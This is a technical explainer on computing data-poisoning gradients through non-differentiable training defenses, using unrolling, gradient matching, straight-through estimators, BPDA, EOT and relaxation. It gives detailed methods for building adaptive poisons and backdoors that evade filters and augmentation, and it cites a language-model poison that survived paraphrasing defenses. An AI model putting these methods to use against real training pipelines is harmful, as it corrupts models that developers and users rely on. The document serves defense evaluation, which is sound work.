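# Computing poisoning gradients through non-differentiable training defenses

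## The poisoning problem and where a defense breaks the gradient

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters a small share of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model learns something that serves the attacker. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower overall accuracy, from targeted attacks, which change the model's answer on chosen inputs, and backdoors, which change it whenever a trigger pattern appears. The *victim* is the party that trains on the poisoned data, or that party's model. Victims can defend against poisoning by discarding suspicious examples, randomly cropping and flipping images, or limiting how much any one example can change the model.

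Many attackers simulate the victim's training and use a gradient to improve their poisoned examples step by step. This *poison gradient* is the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisoned training points, and it gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. Defenses often contain operations that have no useful derivative, and the calculation then returns zeros, noise or nothing. Low attack success in an experiment may therefore mean that no harmful poison exists under the defense, or only that the attacker's search failed to find one.

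### Two nested problems

Poisoning is a bilevel optimization problem: the attacker optimizes a choice whose value depends on the result of the victim's own optimization. For an attacker who wants one particular image misclassified, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, use essentially this form:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(\Delta)\big),\qquad L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\ell\big(F(x^{t},\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

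$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\Delta),\qquad L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\Delta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th of $N$ training images and its label, $\theta$ is the vector of model parameters, $F(x,\theta)$ is the model's output on $x$, and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the output agrees with the label. The attacker changes image $i$ by $\Delta_i$. The set $\mathcal C$ contains the permitted changes, which may alter only the first $P$ images and each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker wants the model to give the target image $x^{t}$ the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$. An attacker who wants more errors overall maximizes the loss on clean validation data instead, as Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) do in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms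 with Back-gradient Optimization*.

The simulated training run in the second line is the *inner loop*, and the attacker's repeated updates to $\Delta$ are the *outer loop*. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when the upper objective is linear and the lower one quadratic, as Mehra and Hamm (2019) note in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*. Attackers can't solve the problem exactly for neural networks, so they use local search.

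A defense changes the second line. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write out the case of a filter that removes anomalous points before training:

$$\beta=B(D_c\cup D_p),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L\big(\theta;\,(D_c\cup D_p)\cap\mathcal F_\beta\big)$$

$D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ the poisoned data. The function $B$ computes the filter's statistics $\beta$, such as the mean of each class, and $\mathcal F_\beta$ is the region of points that pass the filter. Poisoned points now affect the model both by contributing to the training loss and by shifting the statistics that determine which points stay.

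### Three ways to obtain the poison gradient

By the chain rule the poison gradient is

$$\nabla_\Delta L_{\text{adv}}=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\Delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*).$$

Ordinary backpropagation computes the factor on the right. The hard part is computing $\partial\theta^*/\partial\Delta$, which describes how the final parameters change when the training data changes.

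*Implicit differentiation* finds this response without retracing the training run. At a minimum of the training loss, $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*,\Delta)=0$, and this must remain true as $\Delta$ varies. Differentiating the condition gives $M+H\,\partial\theta^*/\partial\Delta=0$, where $H=\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in the parameters, and $M=\partial(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}})/\partial\Delta$ gives the change in the training gradient as the poison moves. Solving and substituting,

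$$\nabla_\Delta L_{\text{adv}}=-M^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*).$$

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, reached the same expression from robust statistics, where an influence function measures the effect of one data point on a fitted model. The derivation requires a twice-differentiable, strictly convex training loss and parameters at its minimum. Inverting $H$ directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, so attackers usually solve a linear system with repeated Hessian-vector products instead. Koh and Liang tested the method on a dog-versus-fish classifier, an Inception network with every layer frozen except the last. They separately attacked each of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Imperceptibly altering one of the 1,800 training images per target flipped 335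 predictions, and altering ten per target flipped all but one. Freezing the lower layers made the inner problem equivalent to logistic regression, which suits the formula far better than training a deep network from scratch.

A defense affects this calculation through the stationarity condition. If it changes the training loss smoothly, $M$ and $H$ change with it and the formula still holds. A hard filter adds or removes whole terms of the sum, so the condition has no derivative where a point crosses the boundary. Constraints on the victim's parameters cause a related failure. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) gives a small example in which the inner solution changes continuously with the data but has a kink, and uses a one-sided derivative there instead. Noise that the victim adds at every step is a worse problem for the method,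 because training may not end at a stationary point.

*Unrolling* treats training as a long computer program and differentiates through its steps. Let $\theta_{t+1}=h_t(\theta_t,\Delta)$ be one update, for $t=0,\dots,T-1$, and let $J_k=\partial h_k/\partial\theta_k$ be the derivative of update $k$ with respect to the parameters that enter it. Then

$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)}{d\Delta}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)^{\top}\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\Delta}.$$

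Each term follows the poison's effect from the step where it entered to the end of training. For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, $J_k$ is $I-\eta H_k$ and $\partial h_t/\partial\Delta$ is $-\eta M_t$, where $H_k$ and $M_t$ are the earlier two matrices evaluated along the training path. Near a strictly convex minimum and with a small enough step size, the sum converges to the inverse-Hessian formula. Unrolling does not need convergence, so it can be used on neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues computed the sum backwards while reversing the parameter updates, so they did not have to store the training run. By controlling 15% of a 100-example spam training set, they raised the error of linear classifiers to as much as 30%.

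Storing a full training run takes a lot of memory, and recomputing it takes a lot of compute, so many attackers differentiate through only part of it. *MetaPoison* (2020) unrolls two steps at a time from 24 models at staggered stages of training. The short horizon is also meant to keep the poison from overfitting to one run, which happens when the attacker uses the exact gradient for a single initialization and batch order.

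In an unrolled gradient, the defense is part of $h_t$, so every operation that clips, drops or randomizes something contributes its own derivative to the product. If the path from the poison into the update has zero derivative at every training step, the whole sum is zero, however much harm the poison would do.

*Gradient matching* avoids simulating the run. Geiping and colleagues take a model already trained on clean data, hold its parameters $\theta$ fixed, and choose poisons whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's goal. They minimize one minus the cosine of the angle between the two:

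$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\;\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\big\|\;\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\|}.$$

If the alignment persists throughout training and the step sizes are small enough, lowering the victim's own loss also lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker optimizes alignment at only one $\theta$, so whether it persists has to be tested experimentally. In a poisoned ResNet-18, a standard image network, the measured alignment stayed positive throughout training.

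The objective contains no training procedure, so it includes a defense only if the attacker adds one. The attacker can put augmentation inside $F$ and clipping around each term of the sum, but a filter has no natural place. If the attacker leaves the filter out, the gradient is still finite and well-behaved, but it is the gradient for a victim who does not filter. This mistake produces no numerical warning, whereas problems in an unrolled run can show up as zeros or infinities.

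### One poisoned image in a defended training step

Suppose the victim augments its images, filters them, clips each example's gradient and adds noise. One step for a batch of $b$ images is then

$$u_i=a(x_i+\Delta_i;\,r_i),\qquad m_i=\mathbf 1\big[s_\beta(u_i,y_i)<\tau\big],\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(u_i,\theta_t),y_i\big),$$

$$\bar g_i=g_i\cdot\min\!\big(1,\,c/\|g_i\|\big),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_i m_i\,\bar g_i+\sigma c\,\xi\Big).$$

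*Augmentation.* The function $a$ transforms the image according to a random draw $r_i$. For any fixed draw, a crop or a flip only rearranges pixels, so it has an exact derivative. But because the draws are random, a gradient for one crop can be a poor guide to the next. Some augmentations add a second obstacle by rounding brightness to a few levels. The rounded output is constant except where it jumps between levels, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists.

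*Filter.* The score $s_\beta$ measures how anomalous the image looks, and the indicator $m_i$ is 1 if the score is below the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. By the product rule, the derivative of the example's contribution $m_i\bar g_i$ is $m_i\,\partial\bar g_i/\partial\Delta_i+\bar g_i\,\partial m_i/\partial\Delta_i$. The second term is zero almost everywhere because $m_i$ is constant on each side of the threshold. While the image passes, the attacker gets a correct gradient for doing more damage but no indication that the image is approaching the threshold. Once the image fails, $m_i=0$ makes the first term zero too, so the gradient gives no direction for bringing the score back below the threshold. The same analysis applies to the many filters that run only once, on raw images before training.

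The filter's parameters also depend on the poison. The victim fits $\beta$ on data that includes the poison, and often sets $\tau$ to discard a fixed percentage of each class. Moving one poisoned image shifts the class mean and can change which other images are discarded. The mean is differentiable, so the attacker can account for this shift in the gradient. An attacker who instead computes $\beta$ once and treats it as a constant optimizes against a different filter from the one the victim fits after the poison is added. In a nearest-neighbor filter, $\beta$ is the entire dataset, and poisoned points can help one another pass by lying close together.

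*Per-example gradient.* The vector $g_i$ is already a derivative with respect to the parameters, so the attacker needs a mixed second derivative to differentiate it with respect to the pixels. Kinks in the network or the loss become jumps in $g_i$. Text poses a more basic problem because a word cannot change by a small amount, so there is no continuous $\Delta_i$ to differentiate with respect to.

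A victim who uses clipping shrinks any gradient $g_i$ longer than $c$ to length $c$. Clipping is continuous but not differentiable at $\|g_i\|=c$. Above that length, its derivative is zero when $g_i$ only grows longer, but not when $g_i$ changes direction.

The noise is a random vector $\xi$ scaled by $\sigma c$. It does not depend on the poison, so for a fixed draw it leaves the derivative of this step unchanged. But it changes all later parameters, and it makes the attacker's real objective an average over possible runs.

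A gradient-descent update is smooth in its inputs when the gradients are. Repeating the update causes problems because products of many matrices $J_k$ tend to grow without limit or shrink toward zero. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, computed exact gradients through entire standard training runs (metagradients) and found that the values were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization, even without a defense.

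Most of these obstructions have counterparts in the older literature on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters after training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) groups these counterparts into shattered gradients (nonexistent or incorrect), stochastic gradients, and exploding or vanishing gradients. The obstruction from statistics fitted on attacked data is specific to poisoning, because a test-time attacker faces a defense that has already been fitted.

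### Why a defense needs an adaptive attack

The strength of a defense depends on the worst poison the attacker can create, and following gradients is only one way to search for it. A training pipeline with a rounding step can have the same harmful poisons as one without it, but a gradient search will stall at the rounding step and find them only in the pipeline without rounding. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identified seven defenses published at a single 2018 conference that relied on this effect.

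An attacker can often compute a useful direction by using a substitute for the step that breaks the gradient. Koh and Liang give an early example with the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s)$, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. Influence calculations that used those zeros badly overestimated the effect of removing training points. When Koh and Liang replaced the hinge with a smooth curve in the calculation, but not in the trained model, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the results of actual retraining. The straight-through estimator (run the true step, differentiate a simpler one), Expectation over Transformation (average gradients over random draws) and relaxation (replace keep-or-drop with a weight between 0 and 1) use the same idea.

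An attacker can sometimes do without the missing derivative. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang treated the filter as a constraint and searched only among points that would pass it. They also placed poisoned points in tight clusters to deceive nearest-neighbor detectors. With 3% poisoned data, their attacks raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, while earlier attacks that ignored the filters failed against every defense they tested. Testing with only the older attacks would have made the same defenses look effective. An attack can also defeat filters without optimizing against them. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the text shows no sign of it. The resulting poison survived 11 data-level defenses, including one that paraphrased every sample.

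An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the specific defense it faces. Geiping and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps against ordinary data augmentation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Their attack succeeded in every trial when the victim did not augment. When the victim augmented and the attacker ignored this, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% when the attacker also applied random shifts, crops and flips and differentiated through them. These averages come from ten target images with eight victim models each. The standard errors of the last two rates are large (about 12 and 6 points), but the difference between the rates is much larger. Someone who saw only the 32.5% result might well have concluded that random cropping is a good defense against poisoning.

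Muñoz-González and colleagues recommend evaluating against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the data, model and training algorithm, because this gives an upper bound on the damage. An attack that ignores the defense can show that the defense is weak if it succeeds, but its failure does not show that the defense is strong. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) states that its general-purpose attack evades several defenses it was not designed for, and that an adaptive attacker with perfect knowledge might do better still. Perfect knowledge yields the upper bound only if the optimization works. If the gradient is poor, the result is an *understated attack*, whose measured success is lower than a better-optimized attacker with the same powers would reach.

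Designers of defenses have often believed they had met this standard. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published test-time defenses whose designers had already attempted adaptive evaluations, and concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tuned to the specific defense. In work on poisoning, *ECLIPSE* (2024) notes that adaptive attacks have compromised many defenses soon after they were proposed, and *TraceGuard* (2026) says the central difficulty of poison detection is that an attacker can optimize away whatever feature a detector uses.

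*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that differentially private training limits the effect of any few examples on the model. That limit holds whether or not the attacker can compute gradients. Other claims of robustness rest on experiment alone. The defense in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) exploits the tendency of poisoned samples to converge faster than clean ones, so its designers tested it against an adaptive attack that slows the poisoned samples down. The attack planted a backdoor that worked 99.99% of the time in an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 0% of the time under the defense. This is better evidence than a test with an off-the-shelf attack, but the defense's own designers optimized the attack, for ten epochs, and a better optimizer might find one that works.

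## Straight-through gradients, averaging over randomness, and relaxation

Researchers developed most substitutes for missing derivatives either to train networks with hard on-off units or to attack defenses that process an image just before a trained model classifies it. Most of the evidence about these substitutes therefore comes from work on problems other than poisoning.

### The straight-through estimator

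Let $y=q(x)$ be a step such as rounding, followed by a loss $L(y)$. The chain rule gives $L'(y)\,q'(x)$, which is zero almost everywhere because $q'$ is. The straight-through estimator computes $y$ with the real $q$ and then sets $q'(x)=1$:

$$\frac{dL}{dx}\approx L'\big(q(x)\big).$$

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to train neurons that output 0 or 1 at random. They called the estimator "clearly biased" because its average differs from the true gradient, but it had the lowest test error (1.39%) of the seven methods they compared in a small test on handwritten digits.

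The method relies on $q(x)$ rising about as fast as $x$ over the distances that matter, even though it is flat over very short ones. Suppose an attacker wants to minimize $(\mathrm{round}(x)-2)^2$ and starts at $x=0.4$, where the rounded value is 0 and the loss is 4. A slight change in $x$ doesn't change the rounded value, so the true derivative is 0 and gradient descent leaves $x$ where it is. The straight-through derivative is $2(0-2)=-4$. With a step size of 0.1, $x$ moves to 0.8, which rounds to 1 and reduces the loss to 1. Four more steps bring $x$ to 1.6, where the loss and the straight-through derivative are both zero.

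The same method fails on $(\mathrm{round}(x)-0.3)^2$. Every $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5 rounds to 0 and gives a loss of 0.09, the lowest possible. But the straight-through derivative in that range is $2(0-0.3)=-0.6$, so descent pushes $x$ upward and out of the range. Just above 0.5, $x$ rounds to 1, the loss jumps to 0.49, and a derivative of 1.4 pushes $x$ back, so $x$ oscillates around 0.5 forever. With the same step size, upward moves of 0.06 have to balance downward moves of 0.14, so $x$ spends 30% of its steps above 0.5 and the average loss is 0.21. A smaller step size doesn't change the 30%, because it shrinks both moves by the same factor.

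*Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022) analyzed this one-variable problem because it also appears in real networks with low-precision weights. In MobileNetV2, a compact image network, trained with 3-bit weights, a large fraction of one layer's weights ended training right at the threshold between two levels. A discrete search over the oscillating weights then lowered the training loss from 1.357 to 1.307, so the straight-through method had missed better solutions nearby. Adding a term that pulls each weight toward its nearest level can stop the oscillation, but rescaling the derivative cannot. A poisoning attacker can partly remedy the problem more simply by keeping the best poison found so far, as measured with the real rounding step, instead of the last one.

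Nagel and colleagues also question what "bias" means when rounding is deterministic, because the true gradient is then zero and an estimator that matched it would be useless. A substitute direction is useful to an attacker if following it lowers the loss computed with the real, non-differentiable step.

### When a straight-through direction still descends

*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) proves that it does so for one small network. The network's first layer applies a weight vector $w$ to each of $m$ patches of the input and outputs 1 where the result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The second layer sums these outputs with weights $v$. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a network of the same form with weights $w^*$ and $v^*$. On any single input, the loss is flat in $w$ almost everywhere. Averaged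 over all inputs, the loss is a smooth function $f$, because turning $w$ slightly flips a first-layer output for a small fraction of inputs. The average loss therefore has a useful gradient even though the average of the per-input gradients is zero.

Yin and colleagues replaced the derivative of the on-off step with the derivative of a simpler function. With the ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, the expected straight-through gradient $\mathbb E[g_{\text{relu}}]$ satisfies

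$$\Big\langle \mathbb E[g_{\text{relu}}],\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\Big\rangle=\frac{\sin\varphi}{2(\sqrt{2\pi})^3\,\|w\|}\,(v^\top v^*)^2\;\ge 0,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. The two directions never oppose each other. If the learning rate is small enough and $w$ stays away from zero, the average loss falls steadily until training reaches a minimum or a saddle point. The same holds for a clipped ReLU, which is flat below 0 and above 1.

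The identity function, the usual choice in attacks, gives an inner product twice as large, but its straight-through gradient does not vanish at certain local minima, so descent keeps moving and the loss goes back up. This resembles the second rounding example, where the identity gave a nonzero gradient at a point that was already optimal. A good substitute has to produce a gradient that points roughly the right way and goes to zero where the true gradient does.

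The choice mattered much more for ResNet-20 than for VGG-11, another image network. With 4-bit activations on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 reached 54% validation accuracy with the identity, 87% with the ReLU and 91% with the clipped ReLU. For VGG-11, the figures were 90%, 92% and 92%. When Yin and colleagues started ResNet-20 from the good solutions obtained with the two ReLU versions and continued training with the identity at a tiny learning rate, the training loss rose.

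The proof covers unlimited Gaussian data and gradients with respect to the weights. A poisoning attacker differentiates with respect to a few particular images, so much less averaging smooths out the jumps. More recent theory also concerns training. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) identifies a regime in which the identity version is exactly subgradient descent on a convex loss, so the identity is not always a poor choice. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) shows that in high dimensions the error stays on a plateau and then drops sharply. If an attacker's outer loop behaves the same way, an evaluator who stops it on the plateau will underestimate the attack.

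### BPDA: a lookalike on the backward pass

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner generalized the straight-through idea in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the true operation $q$ forward and differentiates a smooth function $g$ with $g(x)\approx q(x)$ on the way back. For a defense that cleans up an image before the classifier $F$ sees it, the output is close to the input, and the identity can serve as $g$:

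$$\nabla_x F(q(x))\approx \nabla_u F(u)\big|_{u=q(x)}.$$

The gradient on the right is the classifier's exact gradient, evaluated at the image the classifier actually receives. When Athalye and colleagues also used the lookalike on the forward pass, the attack was far weaker or failed completely, because they were optimizing against a system the defender does not run. Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps than one with exact gradients.

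Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from the 2018 conference. Their attacks completely defeated six of the seven that relied on broken gradients, leaving 0% to 9% accuracy, and partially defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, leaving 55%. One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones followed by zeros. When it was used alone on CIFAR-10, its designers' own attack had left 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0% with the same limit on pixel changes. The other two defenses, which both train on adversarial examples, held up.

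A poor differentiable approximation can also make a weak defense look strong. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, re-evaluated BaRT, a test-time defense that applies a random series of image transformations. The attack in the original evaluation used the derivative of a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this with other ways to compute the gradient, keeping the rest of the attack the same. The table gives the defense's accuracy under each attack, measured on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

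| Defense | Learned lookalike | Identity | Exact where available, learned elsewhere | Exact throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 transformations | 52% | 36% | 25% | impossible |
| 21 differentiable ones | 65% | 41% | not needed | 26% |

The learned lookalikes did worse than the identity, which ignores the transformations altogether. One reason is that each lookalike network could move information by fewer than 11 pixels, so it could not reproduce a crop of a 224-pixel-wide image. The networks had also learned from untouched images, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already altered. Training a network to match a transformation's outputs also does not guarantee that the derivatives match, and because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives, one bad lookalike can ruin the gradient for the whole series.

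Evaluators of test-time defenses still rely on BPDA. *DRIFT* (2025) used it, together with averaging over random draws, to bring four image classifiers protected by JPEG compression to 0% accuracy. A substitute is also useful when an exact derivative exists but takes too much time and memory to compute. For this reason, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) treats a purifier, a generative model that cleans the image in many steps, as the identity.

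### Averaging over random draws

A randomized defense gives a different gradient each time it runs. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to create adversarial images that survive changes of angle and viewpoint, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then used it against randomized defenses. If $a(x;r)$ is the transformed image for random draw $r$, EOT estimates

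$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[L(a(x;r))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(a(x;r_j)\big)$$

with new draws at every step. Using new draws matters. One defense from 2018 randomly resized and padded images, and its designers attacked it with a small, fixed set of patterns. They left 32.8% accuracy and dismissed an attack over more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled new patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to 0%. The earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns.

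The number of draws determines how closely the estimate follows the true gradient. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, and each draw adds independent noise of length 3 with mean zero. Averaging $n$ draws shrinks the noise to $3/\sqrt n$. In a space with many dimensions, noise is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

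$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/n}}.$$

This gives 0.32 for one draw, 0.71 for nine and 0.96 for a hundred. Going from nine draws to a hundred takes eleven times as much computation and improves the direction moderately. With a fixed amount of computation, an attacker may do better by taking more steps with fewer draws each, especially with momentum, which also averages over draws from earlier steps.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that this kind of choice could matter a great deal. They built a random defense from differentiable transformations only, so that every draw had an exact gradient. On Imagenette, plain EOT left 71% accuracy, while their improved attack left 6%. The improved attack averaged the classifier's outputs before computing the loss, gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combined several momentum terms. The momentum change alone lowered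 accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes without momentum lowered it only to 51%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, with plain EOT leaving 34% and the improved attack 30%. The stronger attacks had gradients that varied less between draws.

Averaging cannot restore a derivative that is zero in every draw. Add a uniform random offset $r$ between −0.5 and 0.5 before rounding, and the average of $\mathrm{round}(x+r)$ is exactly $x$, with slope 1. Yet each individual draw has derivative 0, so a thousand draws still average to 0. Moving the derivative inside the average is valid only if the function has no jumps that move with $x$. An attacker can combine EOT with BPDA to get around this:

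1. Draw $n$ random settings of the defense.
2. Run the real defense forward with each setting and compute the loss.
3. Differentiate backward, with the lookalike in place of each step that has no useful derivative.
4. Average the $n$ gradients, update the input and start again with new draws.

The combination still has the lookalike's errors. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes the general point that averaging reduces variance but leaves a consistent error in direction unchanged. With enough draws, the attacker's gradient estimate becomes very precise but still has that error.

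### Relaxation and temperature

A relaxation makes the discrete choice itself continuous. The filter in the previous section kept an image if its anomaly score $s_\beta$ was below the threshold $\tau$. The attacker can replace this decision with a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{(s_\beta-\tau)/\kappa}},\qquad \frac{\partial w}{\partial s_\beta}=-\frac{w(1-w)}{\kappa}.$$

The *temperature* $\kappa$ controls how gradually the weight changes. Take a poisoned image whose score is 1 above the threshold. At $\kappa=1$ it has weight 0.27 and the derivative is −0.20, from which the attacker can see that lowering the score will help. At $\kappa=0.1$ the weight is 0.00005 and the derivative is −0.0005, so the relaxed filter is close to the real one but almost as flat. At $\kappa=10$ the simulated victim gives the image a weight of 0.48, although the real victim would discard it, and the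 derivative is only −0.02.

A relaxed gradient is the exact derivative of the wrong training procedure, which is a different kind of error from the straight-through one. It can lead the attacker to a poison that works at weight 0.48 but has no effect once the real filter removes it. Attackers often start at a high temperature and lower it gradually, and they can check progress by running the real filter.

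For a choice among several categories, such as which word to put in a sentence, attackers can use the Gumbel-Softmax of *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). If category $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and $G_i$ is independent random noise from the Gumbel distribution, picking the category with the largest $\log\pi_i+G_i$ is an exact way to sample. The relaxation replaces that pick with a set of weights:

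$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+G_i)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+G_j)/\kappa\big)}.$$

As $\kappa$ approaches 0, one weight goes to 1 and the rest go to 0, and as $\kappa$ grows, the weights approach equality. Researchers can also use the real choice on the forward pass and the relaxed weights only on the backward pass, which makes the method a form of BPDA. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) does this to train a generative model while lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5.

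### Estimators that need no surrogate derivative

If a discrete choice is random and its probabilities depend smoothly on some parameter, there is an unbiased estimator that never differentiates the loss. Let $z$ be the choice, $p_\lambda(z)$ its probability and $L(z)$ the resulting loss. The *score-function estimator*, also called REINFORCE, follows from the identity

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathbb E\big[L(z)\big]=\mathbb E\Big[L(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\lambda(z)}{\partial\lambda}\Big].$$

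The attacker samples a choice, measures the loss, and shifts probability away from choices with high losses. The drawback is that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample (*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, 2026). *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys this estimator alongside pathwise gradients, the family that includes EOT.

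In a randomized version of the second rounding example, $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and is rounded up to 1 with probability $x$ and down to 0 otherwise. The loss is still $(z-0.3)^2$. The expected loss is $0.09+0.4x$, so its derivative is 0.4 and the attacker should lower $x$. At $x=0.1$ the average straight-through derivative is $2(0.1-0.3)=-0.4$, which has the wrong sign. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the straight-through estimator has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this example shows that this isn't true for every loss. The score-function estimator is correct on average but noisy. It gives 4.9 with probability 0.1 and −0.1 with probability 0.9, so its mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 1.5.

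Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss reduces the variance without changing the mean. Bengio and colleagues derived the best constant for a binary neuron. In this example it is 0.45, which makes both outcomes give exactly 0.4. With thousands of choices the baseline helps much less, because the other choices also change the loss.

The estimator needs randomness whose probabilities the attacker can influence. If the filter is deterministic, the attacker can add randomness by drawing poisons from a probability distribution and adjusting that distribution. This works for any defense, but each measurement of the loss requires training a model.

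*Finite differences* take the same approach to a fixed input: change it, rerun everything and compare the losses. For $(\mathrm{round}(x)-2)^2$ at $x=0.4$, comparing the losses at 0.35 and 0.45 gives a slope of 0, while comparing them at 0.2 and 0.6 gives −7.5. The change has to be large enough to cross a threshold. Doing this for each of the 3,072 values in one CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 training runs. Simultaneous perturbation, a 1992 method that Bengio and colleagues discuss, changes all values at once in a random direction and needs only two runs. But for a smooth loss, one random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the true gradient, and averaging over enough directions to raise the cosine to 0.71 again takes about 6,000 runs. The two runs in each comparison should also share the same random seed, because differences between seeds can be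 larger than the effect of the poison.

### From test time to training

At test time, the defense processes one image and passes it to a fixed model. In poisoning, the defense is part of a training run that may take thousands of steps, and the attacker has to use a substitute for it at every step. Gradient matching avoids most of this repetition but ignores how the defense changes the training path.

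In the unrolled gradient of the previous section, the damage depends on which derivative the attacker replaces. Rounding the pixels affects only $\partial h_t/\partial\Delta$, the poison's direct effect on step $t$. Once the attacker has run the real rounding step, the derivatives with respect to the parameters are exact. An error in the substitute therefore enters each term of the sum once. But when the defense's behavior depends on the current model, as with gradient clipping or a filter that uses the model's own features, a substitute can change the state derivatives $J_k$ as well. If the attacker uses $J_k+E_k$ instead of $J_k$, the poison's effect from step $t$ arrives at the end of training multiplied by

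$$(J_{T-1}+E_{T-1})\cdots(J_{t+1}+E_{t+1}).$$

Each error passes through the derivatives of all later steps and combines with their errors. The section on clipping and noise in DP-SGD gives a numerical example.

Test-time defenses that contain a loop offer some indirect evidence. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) proposes a defense that alters each image with several steps of gradient descent before classifying it. The paper reports that BPDA found adversarial examples when the defense took up to two steps, but hardly any when it took more than four. The paper counts this as robustness, but it could equally mean that BPDA's approximation gets worse as the loop gets longer. The result does not distinguish between these explanations.

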